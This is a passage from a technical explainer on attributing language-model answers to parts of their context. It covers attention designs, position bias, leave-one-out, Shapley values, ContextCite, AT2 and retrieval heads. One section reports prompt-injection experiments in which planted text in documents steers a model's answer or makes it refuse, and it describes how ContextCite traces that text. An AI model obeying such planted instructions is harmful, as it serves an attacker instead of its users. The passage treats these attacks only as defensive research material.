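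Some systems with a pure sliding window keep the first few tokens, commonly four, permanently within reach. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes a catastrophic fall in performance when these tokens, called attention sinks, are lost. The model may therefore still be able to read the first words of a system prompt directly long after the rest has moved out of the window.

### Sparse attention

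In sparse attention, a small selector decides which earlier tokens each new token reads. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the selector's score for a new token t and an earlier token s:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum runs over the selector's own heads, numbered j. Each head derives a query q(t, j) and a weight w(t, j) from the new token, and k(s) is the key of the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then reads the k highest-scoring tokens. When k is 2,048, that is 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. DeepSeek trained the selector to imitate the attention weights that the model produced when it could read all the earlier tokens.

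A token that the selector rejects still enters part of the calculation, because the selector scores all preceding tokens at every layer before choosing among them (*IndexCache*, 2026). A token rejected in one layer may also be selected in another.

The selection rule changes the effect of removing a token. Suppose the selector keeps two tokens, and three candidates score 5, 4 and 3. Removing the third changes nothing at this step, as long as the other tokens' vectors stay the same, whereas in ordinary attention removing the weakest token would raise the other weights. If the first token is removed, the selector keeps the third instead. A test that deletes a selected passage therefore measures the combined effect of losing that passage and adding its replacement, much as removing a retrieved passage could let the spring sale notice into the context.

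Scoring every earlier token takes a lot of computation in long contexts, so some software approximates the selection. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures such methods by the share of the true top k tokens that they recover. When this share is below 100%, the same weights and text can give a different selection under different software, so an auditor would need to know which method was running.

DeepSeek-V4 combines selection with compression. In some layers, it merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and selects from those entries. In others, it merges every 128 tokens and reads all the resulting entries. The compressing layers also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the number of compressing layers in the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a context of a million tokens, this works out as follows:

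| Type of layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Layers | Compressed entries available | Compressed entries read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window only | 2 | None | None |
| Four tokens per entry, with selection | 21 | 250,000 | 512 |
| 128 tokens per entry, no selection | 20 | About 7,800 | All |

A new token can draw on any passage in the context, because the 20 layers without selection read a compressed version of all of it. The layers with selection read only about 0.2% of the compressed entries, so a single sentence may reach the new token only as part of a blend of 128 tokens. Even the lighter compression blurs the boundaries between sources. Each of its entries draws on eight tokens, because neighbouring entries overlap, so one entry can contain the end of one passage and the start of the next.

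### Recurrent and hybrid layers

A recurrent layer keeps no separate record of each token. It maintains a state of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. In a simple version:

Sₜ = a · Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In some language models, each token adds to a running state, and only a share of the old state survives each step. If that share is 99%, about 37% of a token's original contribution remains after 100 further tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. Mamba, a design of this kind, varies how much it retains according to the text, so an important detail can last much longer than an unimportant one.

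Every earlier token can in principle affect the next one, because each has a path through the state. But a state of fixed size can't distinguish every possible long text, so some details must eventually be lost. A sliding window cuts off text at a known distance, but the loss from a fixed-size state depends on what the text contains, so an auditor can't tell from the design alone which details survived.

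Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers but keeps full attention layers at intervals, so a later token can still attend directly to any earlier position.

The recurrent state also makes it harder to remove a source. An attention cache has separate entries that software can delete or hide, but the state is a single mixture. When Zhou and colleagues hid old records from Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid model, they could do so only in its attention layers, and the recurrent states still held whatever they had taken in from those records. In one of their tests, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Qwen3.8-27B gave the complete answer in all 60 such cases even with the first record hidden. The recurrent state may not explain this, because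 Llama-3.1-70B has no recurrent layers and also answered all 60 correctly. Each quantity in the test always had the same unit, so the models may have guessed it.

### Position in a long context

A passage's position in the input can also affect whether the model uses it. In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues described an effect they called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) recounts that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, and significantly worse when it was in the middle. Later work linked this to the extra attention that models give to the first and last positions regardless of content.

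The effect is much smaller in more recent models, at least with moderate amounts of text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents at a time, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions, and some gap between the best and worst of five positions would appear by chance.

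The authors conclude that larger models are less sensitive to position, but the pattern isn't consistent. Averaged over four languages, the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 4.1 points, the same as for Qwen3-8B, which has about 1/200 as many weights. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. Twenty documents take up only a small part of a million-token window, so the results don't rule out larger effects in much longer contexts.

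Other evidence suggests that the effect of position depends on the task. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-document test, accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to work with single words or whole paragraphs. When they had to restore a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on overlapping words and simple connectors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes earlier findings that some models favour the beginning and others the end. It also cites a 2025 result that position matters little in practical retrieval systems, where it affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

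Other text in the context can make a model favour certain answer positions. In multiple-choice tests, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer between options A and D. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by 1.6 points with no worked examples in the prompt and by 10.1 points with five. The examples contained none of the answers, but they probably affected which option the model favoured. Position made less difference when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

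The travel assistant's software pastes the highest-ranked passage first, so the fare conditions are both the best match and the first of the three passages. If they influenced the reply, an investigator can't tell from one run how much of that influence came from their position, but could run the model again with the same passages in a different order.

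## Measuring influence by removing parts of the input

The most direct way to test whether a passage influenced an answer is to run the model again without it. Most methods of contributive attribution are versions of this test. They differ in which passages they remove together, and that choice can determine whether a passage gets any credit.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out attribution removes each source in turn. Liu and colleagues define the score of source sᵢ as

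score(sᵢ) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C \ sᵢ)

R is the original answer, Q is the question, C is the context, and C \ sᵢ is the context without source sᵢ. The software supplies the original answer instead of having the model write a new one, and reads the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. This takes a single forward pass. A score of 0.69 means that removing the source halved the probability of the answer, and a negative score means that removing it made the answer more likely. A context of 98 sentences needs 99 passes, one for each removal and one for the complete context.

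### Two passages with the same date

Suppose two passages, A and B, both state the date in the answer, as happened with the travel assistant. The model gives the answer these probabilities:

| Passages in the context | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either passage A or passage B alone lowers the probability by 0.02 (also about 0.02 on the logarithmic scale), while removing both lowers it by 0.80. Each leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one passage, but someone who read the two scores as shares of the total would wrongly conclude that the passages hardly mattered.

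The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, gives a different result here. To compute it, we start with neither passage, add them one at a time in every possible order, and average what each one adds. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a gain of 0.78. If it comes second, it adds only 0.02. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.40, and B's is the same. The two values add up to 0.80, the full effect of having both passages.

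For n sources, *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum is over every set S of sources other than i. Here, v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the sources in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in S come before source i. With two sources, both fractions are 1/2, so φ for A is ½(0.88 − 0.10) + ½(0.90 − 0.88) = 0.40.

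Both numbers are valid. An auditor who wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without passage A needs the 0.02, while one who has to divide credit between two publishers would probably prefer the 0.40.

The Shapley value takes far more computation than leave-one-out. Six retrieved documents have 64 subsets, which is manageable, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the formula to retrieved documents in this way. But 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, so for longer lists researchers have to estimate the average from a sample of subsets. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose which text to keep in a context, found leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable when computation is limited.

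Duplicates cause the same problem when the contributors are AI agents. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent in a group gets an identical clone. Leave-one-out scores then collapse, because a removed agent's clone can do the same work. Even in one case without clones, leave-one-out gave three agents scores of 0, 8 and 0, when the reference values were 3, 11 and 0.

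### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sources at once and works out the individual effects afterwards.

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Make n shortened contexts, keeping or dropping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each shortened context, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)).
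4. Fit a linear formula that predicts these values from the list of sources that each context kept.
5. Read the weight of each source in the formula as its score.

The formula is

predicted value = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vⱼ is 1 if the context kept source j and 0 if it didn't. A linear formula can predict any number, but a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so step 3 stretches the scale. Probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 become −2.2, 0 and 2.2.

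In the example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite scored 98 sentences from only 32 shortened contexts. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero by penalising their total size. This works if only a few sources matter. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, and only with the logarithm of the number in the context. The results for Antarctica fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two important sentences remained in the context. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each, as a linear formula assumes.

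The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although a computer can do them in parallel. The same runs can provide scores for every sentence of the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge scores by two measures. One is the *top-k log-probability drop*, which is how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed together. A larger drop means that the method found more influential sources. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, because leave-one-out tests removing each source on its own. It can do worse than other methods at k = 3 or k = 5, for instance when it ranks three minor sentences above both copies of a repeated date.

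The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the sources' scores predict the probability of the answer when some sources are removed. To compute it, one removes sources at random to make a new set of shortened contexts, then adds up the scores of the sources that remain in each. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the answer. It is 1 if the totals put the shortened contexts in the right order and about 0 if they don't help predict the order.

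The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. The tasks were to summarise news articles (CNN DailyMail, 32 sentences on average), answer questions that need information from several documents (HotpotQA, 42 sentences), and answer questions about whole Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA, 166 sentences). With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning on both measures, and more runs could improve its results further. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. More limited tests on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test a model as large as those that large providers run today.

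ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, a regression method that estimates Shapley values by giving extra weight to contexts with nearly all or nearly none of the sources. Removing ContextCite's top-ranked sources caused larger drops, especially when there were few runs. Shapley values divide credit more fairly, but that helps little if the available runs can't estimate them well.

### Three uses of the scores

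Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check whether answers were correct. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. They then showed the same model only the top-ranked sources for each answer and asked whether those sources justified the answer. The model's probability of replying "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than it did when the model saw the whole context.

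They also had the model answer again from the top-ranked sources alone, and its answers improved on both collections, even though those sources had produced the original answers, errors included. Their explanation is that the model sometimes finds the right sentence but misreads it because of the irrelevant text around it. Removing that text can correct a misreading, but it can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentence.

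In the third use, they looked for text that an attacker had planted in a document to control the answer:

| Attack | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions, Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Computer-optimised text, Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Computer-optimised text, Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's main text gives a rate of more than 95% for both handwritten and optimised attacks. That is roughly right for all the cases pooled, but the two sets on Phi-3-mini fall short of it. The 22 optimised attacks were also the few that worked out of about 1,000 attempts. (TracLLM, a later method, traces planted text in longer contexts.)

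ContextCite sometimes gave its highest score to a sentence other than the planted text. In one case, the planted instruction made the model mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, but the rest of the answer still came from the article, so other sentences got higher scores. In another, the planted text was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite gave its highest score to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

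### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT to approximate leave-one-out scores for large models. It combines several savings.

AttriBoT reuses the cached keys and values for the text before a removed sentence and recomputes everything after it, so none of the vectors it uses were computed from the removed sentence. This halves the work in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.

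AttriBoT can also score whole paragraphs first by removing them one at a time, keep those with the highest scores, and then test the sentences inside them. For a document of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, exact leave-one-out needs 100 removals from the full text. If AttriBoT keeps two paragraphs, it needs ten removals from the full text and 20 from a text a fifth as long, or about one-seventh of the computation. The shortcut relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.

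Using a smaller model of the same family saves the most computation. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how removals change that answer's probability. For answers by Llama 3.1 70B, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also just shortlist sources for the large model to score again. When Liu and colleagues kept the small model's ten top-ranked sources, they retained 85% of the sources with unusually high exact scores.

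Together these steps made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences that matter, a 300-fold speed-up reduced agreement with those marks by only about 10%.

The paragraph shortcut could easily fail when a date is repeated. If each copy is in a different paragraph, removing either paragraph changes little because the other copy remains, and AttriBoT may discard both paragraphs before it tests any sentences.

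None of these savings comes with a guarantee. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* gives one under an assumption called stability, which roughly means that the effects of combined removals shrink quickly as the combinations grow. Its algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, using about √(log(1/ε)) / ε model evaluations, up to a constant factor. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the context, but halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles it. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The experiments so far use Llama-3.2-1B and a small retrieval task.

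### Models that reveal no probabilities

All the methods so far need the probability of a given answer, but many commercial models return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, which can work with text alone. It changes part of the input, has the model generate a new answer and measures how similar that answer is to the original. If the new answer differs a lot, the changed part was important. One such similarity measure is BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare the meanings of two texts.

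MExGen begins with large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Its scoring methods include C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear formula, as ContextCite does, but changes only a few units at a time and uses a fixed number of runs per unit, for example ten. L-SHAP estimates a unit's Shapley value from combinations of neighbouring units. Distant paragraphs stay in place throughout, so L-SHAP can't detect that one of them repeats the same date.

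To compare methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the parts of the input that each method ranked highest, step by step, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Better methods give a larger area under the resulting curve. PartitionSHAP is an existing method from a widely used software library.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
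| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 (text only) | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN DailyMail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN DailyMail summaries, Flan-UL2 (text only) | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

MExGen's advantage over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBart and small for the other two models. All three models are old, but *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since applied MExGen to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, scoring sentences first and then the words of the top-scoring sentence. The published version of the MExGen paper (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also reports that MExGen's explanations are more faithful than models' own explanations of their answers.

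Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using probabilities where they are available, because scores based on them did well on every measure the team tried. Yet when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, they judged the ones based on BERTScore to be more faithful. The participants could see only the article, the summary and the highlighted text, so they were judging which explanation looked convincing, which may have little to do with what the model used.

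### Contexts that nobody would write

Removing text can leave a context unlike what the model normally receives. In the Antarctica example, a typical shortened context has only about half of the 98 sentences. If the answer's probability falls, the cause may be the strange text and not the missing information. Removal can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

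Leave-one-out and C-LIME keep the context more natural by changing less of it at a time. This makes repetition harder to detect, because tests that make small changes rarely remove both copies of a repeated fact.

Another approach is to hide the text instead of deleting it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* does this with a method that can also hide a token only partly. Hiding text keeps the context the same length, but the model may never have been trained on text with unreadable gaps either.

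Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps altogether. They treat one token of the prompt as unknown and average the probability of the answer over every token that could stand there, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt:

score = log [ p(answer | prompt) / Σₜ p(answer | prompt with t in that position) · p(t | rest of the prompt) ]

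A negative score means the answer would have been more likely on average with other tokens in that position. For Llama-3.2-1B, part of the word "Passage" at the start of a prompt had a negative score, and the model had given a muddled answer. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became coherent. But the sum for a single position covers the model's whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven short prompts, and averaging over every possible replacement for a whole passage would be infeasible.

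### Facts that work only together

Some questions need two facts at once, such as which fare a traveller bought and when refunds on that fare end. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with both facts and 0.10 otherwise. Compare this with the repeated date:

| Case | Both | Either alone | Neither | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same date twice | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
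| Two facts needed together | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The Shapley values are identical, although either source is enough in one case and both are needed in the other. A linear formula fitted to all four contexts on the logit scale, without a penalty, also gives the same result for both cases, with a weight of 2.2 for each source. Leave-one-out scores do differ between the cases, but for the two facts they add up to 1.60, twice the total effect.

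This failure can be detected because the linear formula's predictions don't match the true probabilities. For the repeated date, it predicts about 0.96 with both sources, 0.73 with one and 0.23 with neither, but the true values are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest holding back a few shortened contexts and checking the formula's predictions on them before trusting its weights. They found linear formulas broadly accurate in practice, and the method did well even on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. An auditor who suspects two sources can run all four combinations of keeping and removing them, but testing every pair among 98 sentences would mean testing 4,753 pairs.

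Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear formulas to fail when many sources contain the same information. With six copies of a fact, a randomly shortened context omits all six only once in 64 times on average. There is about a 60% chance that none of 32 runs omits all six, in which case the runs provide no evidence that the fact mattered.

### The size of the units

When a fact is split between two units, the model can need both to use it. If one sentence names the fare and the next gives the date, sentence-level leave-one-out may count the full effect twice, once for each sentence, while passage-level leave-one-out counts it once. The correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores suggests that such cases were uncommon on HotpotQA, but that is only one dataset.

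Words are harder to score than sentences because they depend on each other more. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences. Even so, for a question about points scored in the third quarter of a football game, it correctly gave its highest score to "scoreless" in "a scoreless third quarter".

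### Testing removal by removal

The top-k drop, the linear datamodeling score and MExGen's curves all check scores by removing text, and most of those scores also come from removing text. Removal is the right test if influence means what would change if a source were absent, but removing one source, five sources or a random half can give different rankings, and methods score better on measures that use removals similar to their own. For example, Liu and colleagues judge AttriBoT and ContextCite mainly by how well they recover the top leave-one-out sources. ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, and a method that gave full credit to both copies of a repeated date could score lower for doing so.

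Tests are more convincing when the correct answer is known independently. In the planted-text experiments, the researchers knew which sentence was the attack, and ContextCite usually found it. Abbas and colleagues used their altered values for a harder test of whether removal scores could show if a claim came from the passages or from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, which they ran on one model with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51.

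They attribute the weak results to redundancy, since another passage or the model's own knowledge can often supply the same value. Planted text is easier to identify because it usually produces an answer that nothing else in the context would.

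## Measuring influence from attention, gradients and internal features

A method that removes text has to run the model again for every altered context. A single run produces thousands of attention weights and a running vector at every position in every layer, so researchers have tried to work out influence from those numbers instead. This usually takes less computation and can show how a source affected the answer. But the numbers are easy to misread, and researchers still check most of these methods by removing something.

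### Raw attention weights

Researchers used to treat attention weights as importance scores, highlighting the words with the largest weights to explain a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks (a common design before transformers) with a single attention layer.

One network put a large attention weight on "waste" in a film review containing the words "what a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, which meant strongly negative. Jain and Wallace then found a very different set of weights, concentrated on other words such as "was", that produced the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. If large weights identified the words responsible for the score, "waste" and "was" would both have to be responsible.

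They also ranked the words of each text by attention, by leave-one-out and by gradients (explained below), and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Texts | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
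| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that need two facts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

The simpler network in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word already contains information from the words around it, so the attention weight on one word may actually be passing on information from its neighbours. This probably explains much of the difference between the last two columns. In a transformer, the same mixing happens in every layer.

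Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights without changing the rest of the trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, including comparing learned weights with uniform ones and training a complete network to make the same predictions with different attention. They could find reliable alternative weights, but these did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so they concluded that the earlier work hadn't disproved the usefulness of attention for explanation.

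*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the point of the dispute. The main studies were all meant to identify which input tokens were responsible for a prediction. The paper argued that there was little reason to prefer attention for this, since other methods, including gradients, were designed for exactly that purpose.

That dispute was about networks with one set of attention weights, whereas a current model has many heads that do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini lists a kicker's field goals from a football report as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put large weights on those three numbers, while two heads in other layers attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

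An average of attention weights also includes the attention sinks, so the opening words of a system prompt could appear influential in almost any answer. It misses indirect paths, because the weight on a position also covers information that earlier layers moved there from other positions. The weights contribute to the model's whole prediction, not only to the token it writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to text relevant to both, even though only one of them appears in the answer.

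### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when part of the input changes slightly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' version gives source s the score

score(s) = Σᵢ ‖∂ log p(Y | C, X) / ∂eᵢ‖₁

The sum runs over the tokens of the source, and eᵢ is the embedding of token i. The fraction is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes with each number in that embedding, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of those rates. Because the signs are dropped, the score can't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. Computing it requires a backward pass, which works from the output back through every layer. One pass covers all the sources, but it needs a lot of extra memory and computation.

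The effect of a small change can also fail to predict the effect of a large one. Suppose an output equals a + b but can't exceed 1, where a and b are the strengths of two passages containing the same date. If both strengths are 1, slightly weakening either passage changes nothing, so both gradients are zero, yet removing both passages takes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a variant that needs more computation, averages the gradient while raising both strengths together from 0 to 1. Each passage's gradient is 1 until the strengths reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each passage gets a score of 0.5.

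### AT2

Attribution with Attention, or AT2, is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' attempt to keep the low cost of attention while learning which heads to trust. It gives each head one coefficient. To score a source for a statement Y, AT2 first works out how much attention each head paid to the source:

Aₗₕ(s) = (1/|Y|) Σⱼ Σᵢ (weight on token i of the source when the model wrote token j of Y)

Here l is the layer, h is the head and |Y| is the number of tokens in the statement. The score is then a weighted sum over all heads:

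score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s)

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it. Two heads are enough to show what they do. In this invented case, head 1 tends to find the text that the model is using, and head 2 mostly attends to the start of the context:

| Source | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score with θ = 2.0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
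| Fare conditions | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.605 |
| System prompt | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.260 |

The plain average ranks the system prompt first, and AT2 ranks the fare conditions first.

The coefficients come from removals:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's answers.
2. For each one, hide every token of the source material with a probability of one half, and compute the probability of the original statement. Do this 32 times.
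3. Start with equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging.
4. Adjust them until the summed scores of the tokens still visible match the measured probabilities, on the logit scale, as closely as possible.

ContextCite starts over for each new answer, while AT2 learns its coefficients once and reuses them. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers at 32 passes each, so AT2 saves computation only when there are more answers than that to examine.

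After training, AT2's scoring on Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. This was true even when the software had to recompute the attention weights, which popular implementations such as FlashAttention never store. ContextCite needs at least 32 forward passes for similar accuracy, which take more than 60 times as long as AT2's scoring if they run one after another.

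Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. For retrieved or supplied context, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples of each. AT2 was consistently more accurate than plain averaging and gradients, and about as accurate as ContextCite when ContextCite used many removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which averaging did badly.

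They then tested whether AT2 could find which parts of a model's own written reasoning influenced its final reply. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and the questions came from a reading test that often requires arithmetic and from a survey of opinions on world affairs. AT2 again beat averaging and gradients and came close to ContextCite. Coefficients learned from general problems in law, logic and mathematics worked nearly as well as those learned from the test tasks.

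AT2 could also improve answers. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose more than when they chose the passages with averaging or with 32 runs of ContextCite. They had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

AT2 learns from the effects of removing inputs, so it can at best reproduce those effects. Its score is a plain sum, so it has the same problems as ContextCite with repeated facts and with facts that work only together. The useful heads are in different places in different models (mainly the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini, throughout the model in Llama-3.1-8B), so AT2 must be trained separately for each model. The largest model in these tests had eight billion parameters.

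### Retrieval heads

AT2 learns which attention heads are useful, but not what they do. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one kind of head, the retrieval head, which copies text from the context into the answer.

To find them, the team hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. One sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day. A head gets credit for a token when it puts its largest weight on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model writes the same token. The retrieval score is

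retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (tokens in the hidden sentence)

An attention head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placing the sentence at ten different depths. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the same procedure.

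In every model studied, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of the model they came from. In a Llama 2 model extended to long texts, 12 heads copied at least part of the sentence in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases in certain contexts.

A head could attend to the right token without affecting the answer, so the team switched heads off to test their effect. With the 50 strongest retrieval heads disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the hidden sentence. Disabling random heads did much less harm. With a few of the strongest disabled, a model might still reproduce part of the sentence, mentioning the sandwich but omitting the park. With all of them disabled, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as a recommendation to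 visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

The effect of disabling retrieval heads depended on whether the task needed the context. In Mistral-7B, disabling them lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. On general knowledge and mathematics tests, it made little difference when the model answered at once, presumably because the answers came from the weights. It made a large difference when the model wrote out its reasoning first, since it then had to keep drawing on the question and its earlier steps.

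When a model invented an answer with no heads disabled, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, a typical attention sink. An auditor could treat this pattern as a warning sign, but its absence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the heads were sometimes active and copied from the wrong part of the text. The retrieval score also counts only exact copies, so a head that helped a model turn "12 May" into "the twelfth of May" might score low.

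*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses such heads to find evidence in long documents with text and images. To select them, its authors replaced a known piece of evidence with material from another document and kept the heads whose attention to that place fell the most. They then gave Qwen3-VL-30B a document, a question and an answer together, and read the location of the evidence from the selected heads. This took 2.2 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds for asking the same model to write out its sources, and it was more accurate. But the benchmark rewards finding the evidence that supports a given answer. In the earlier terms this is corroborative attribution, even though the method reads the model's internals, and a good score on it doesn't show what caused an answer. (AttnTrace also uses attention weights, to trace planted text.)

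### Attribution graphs

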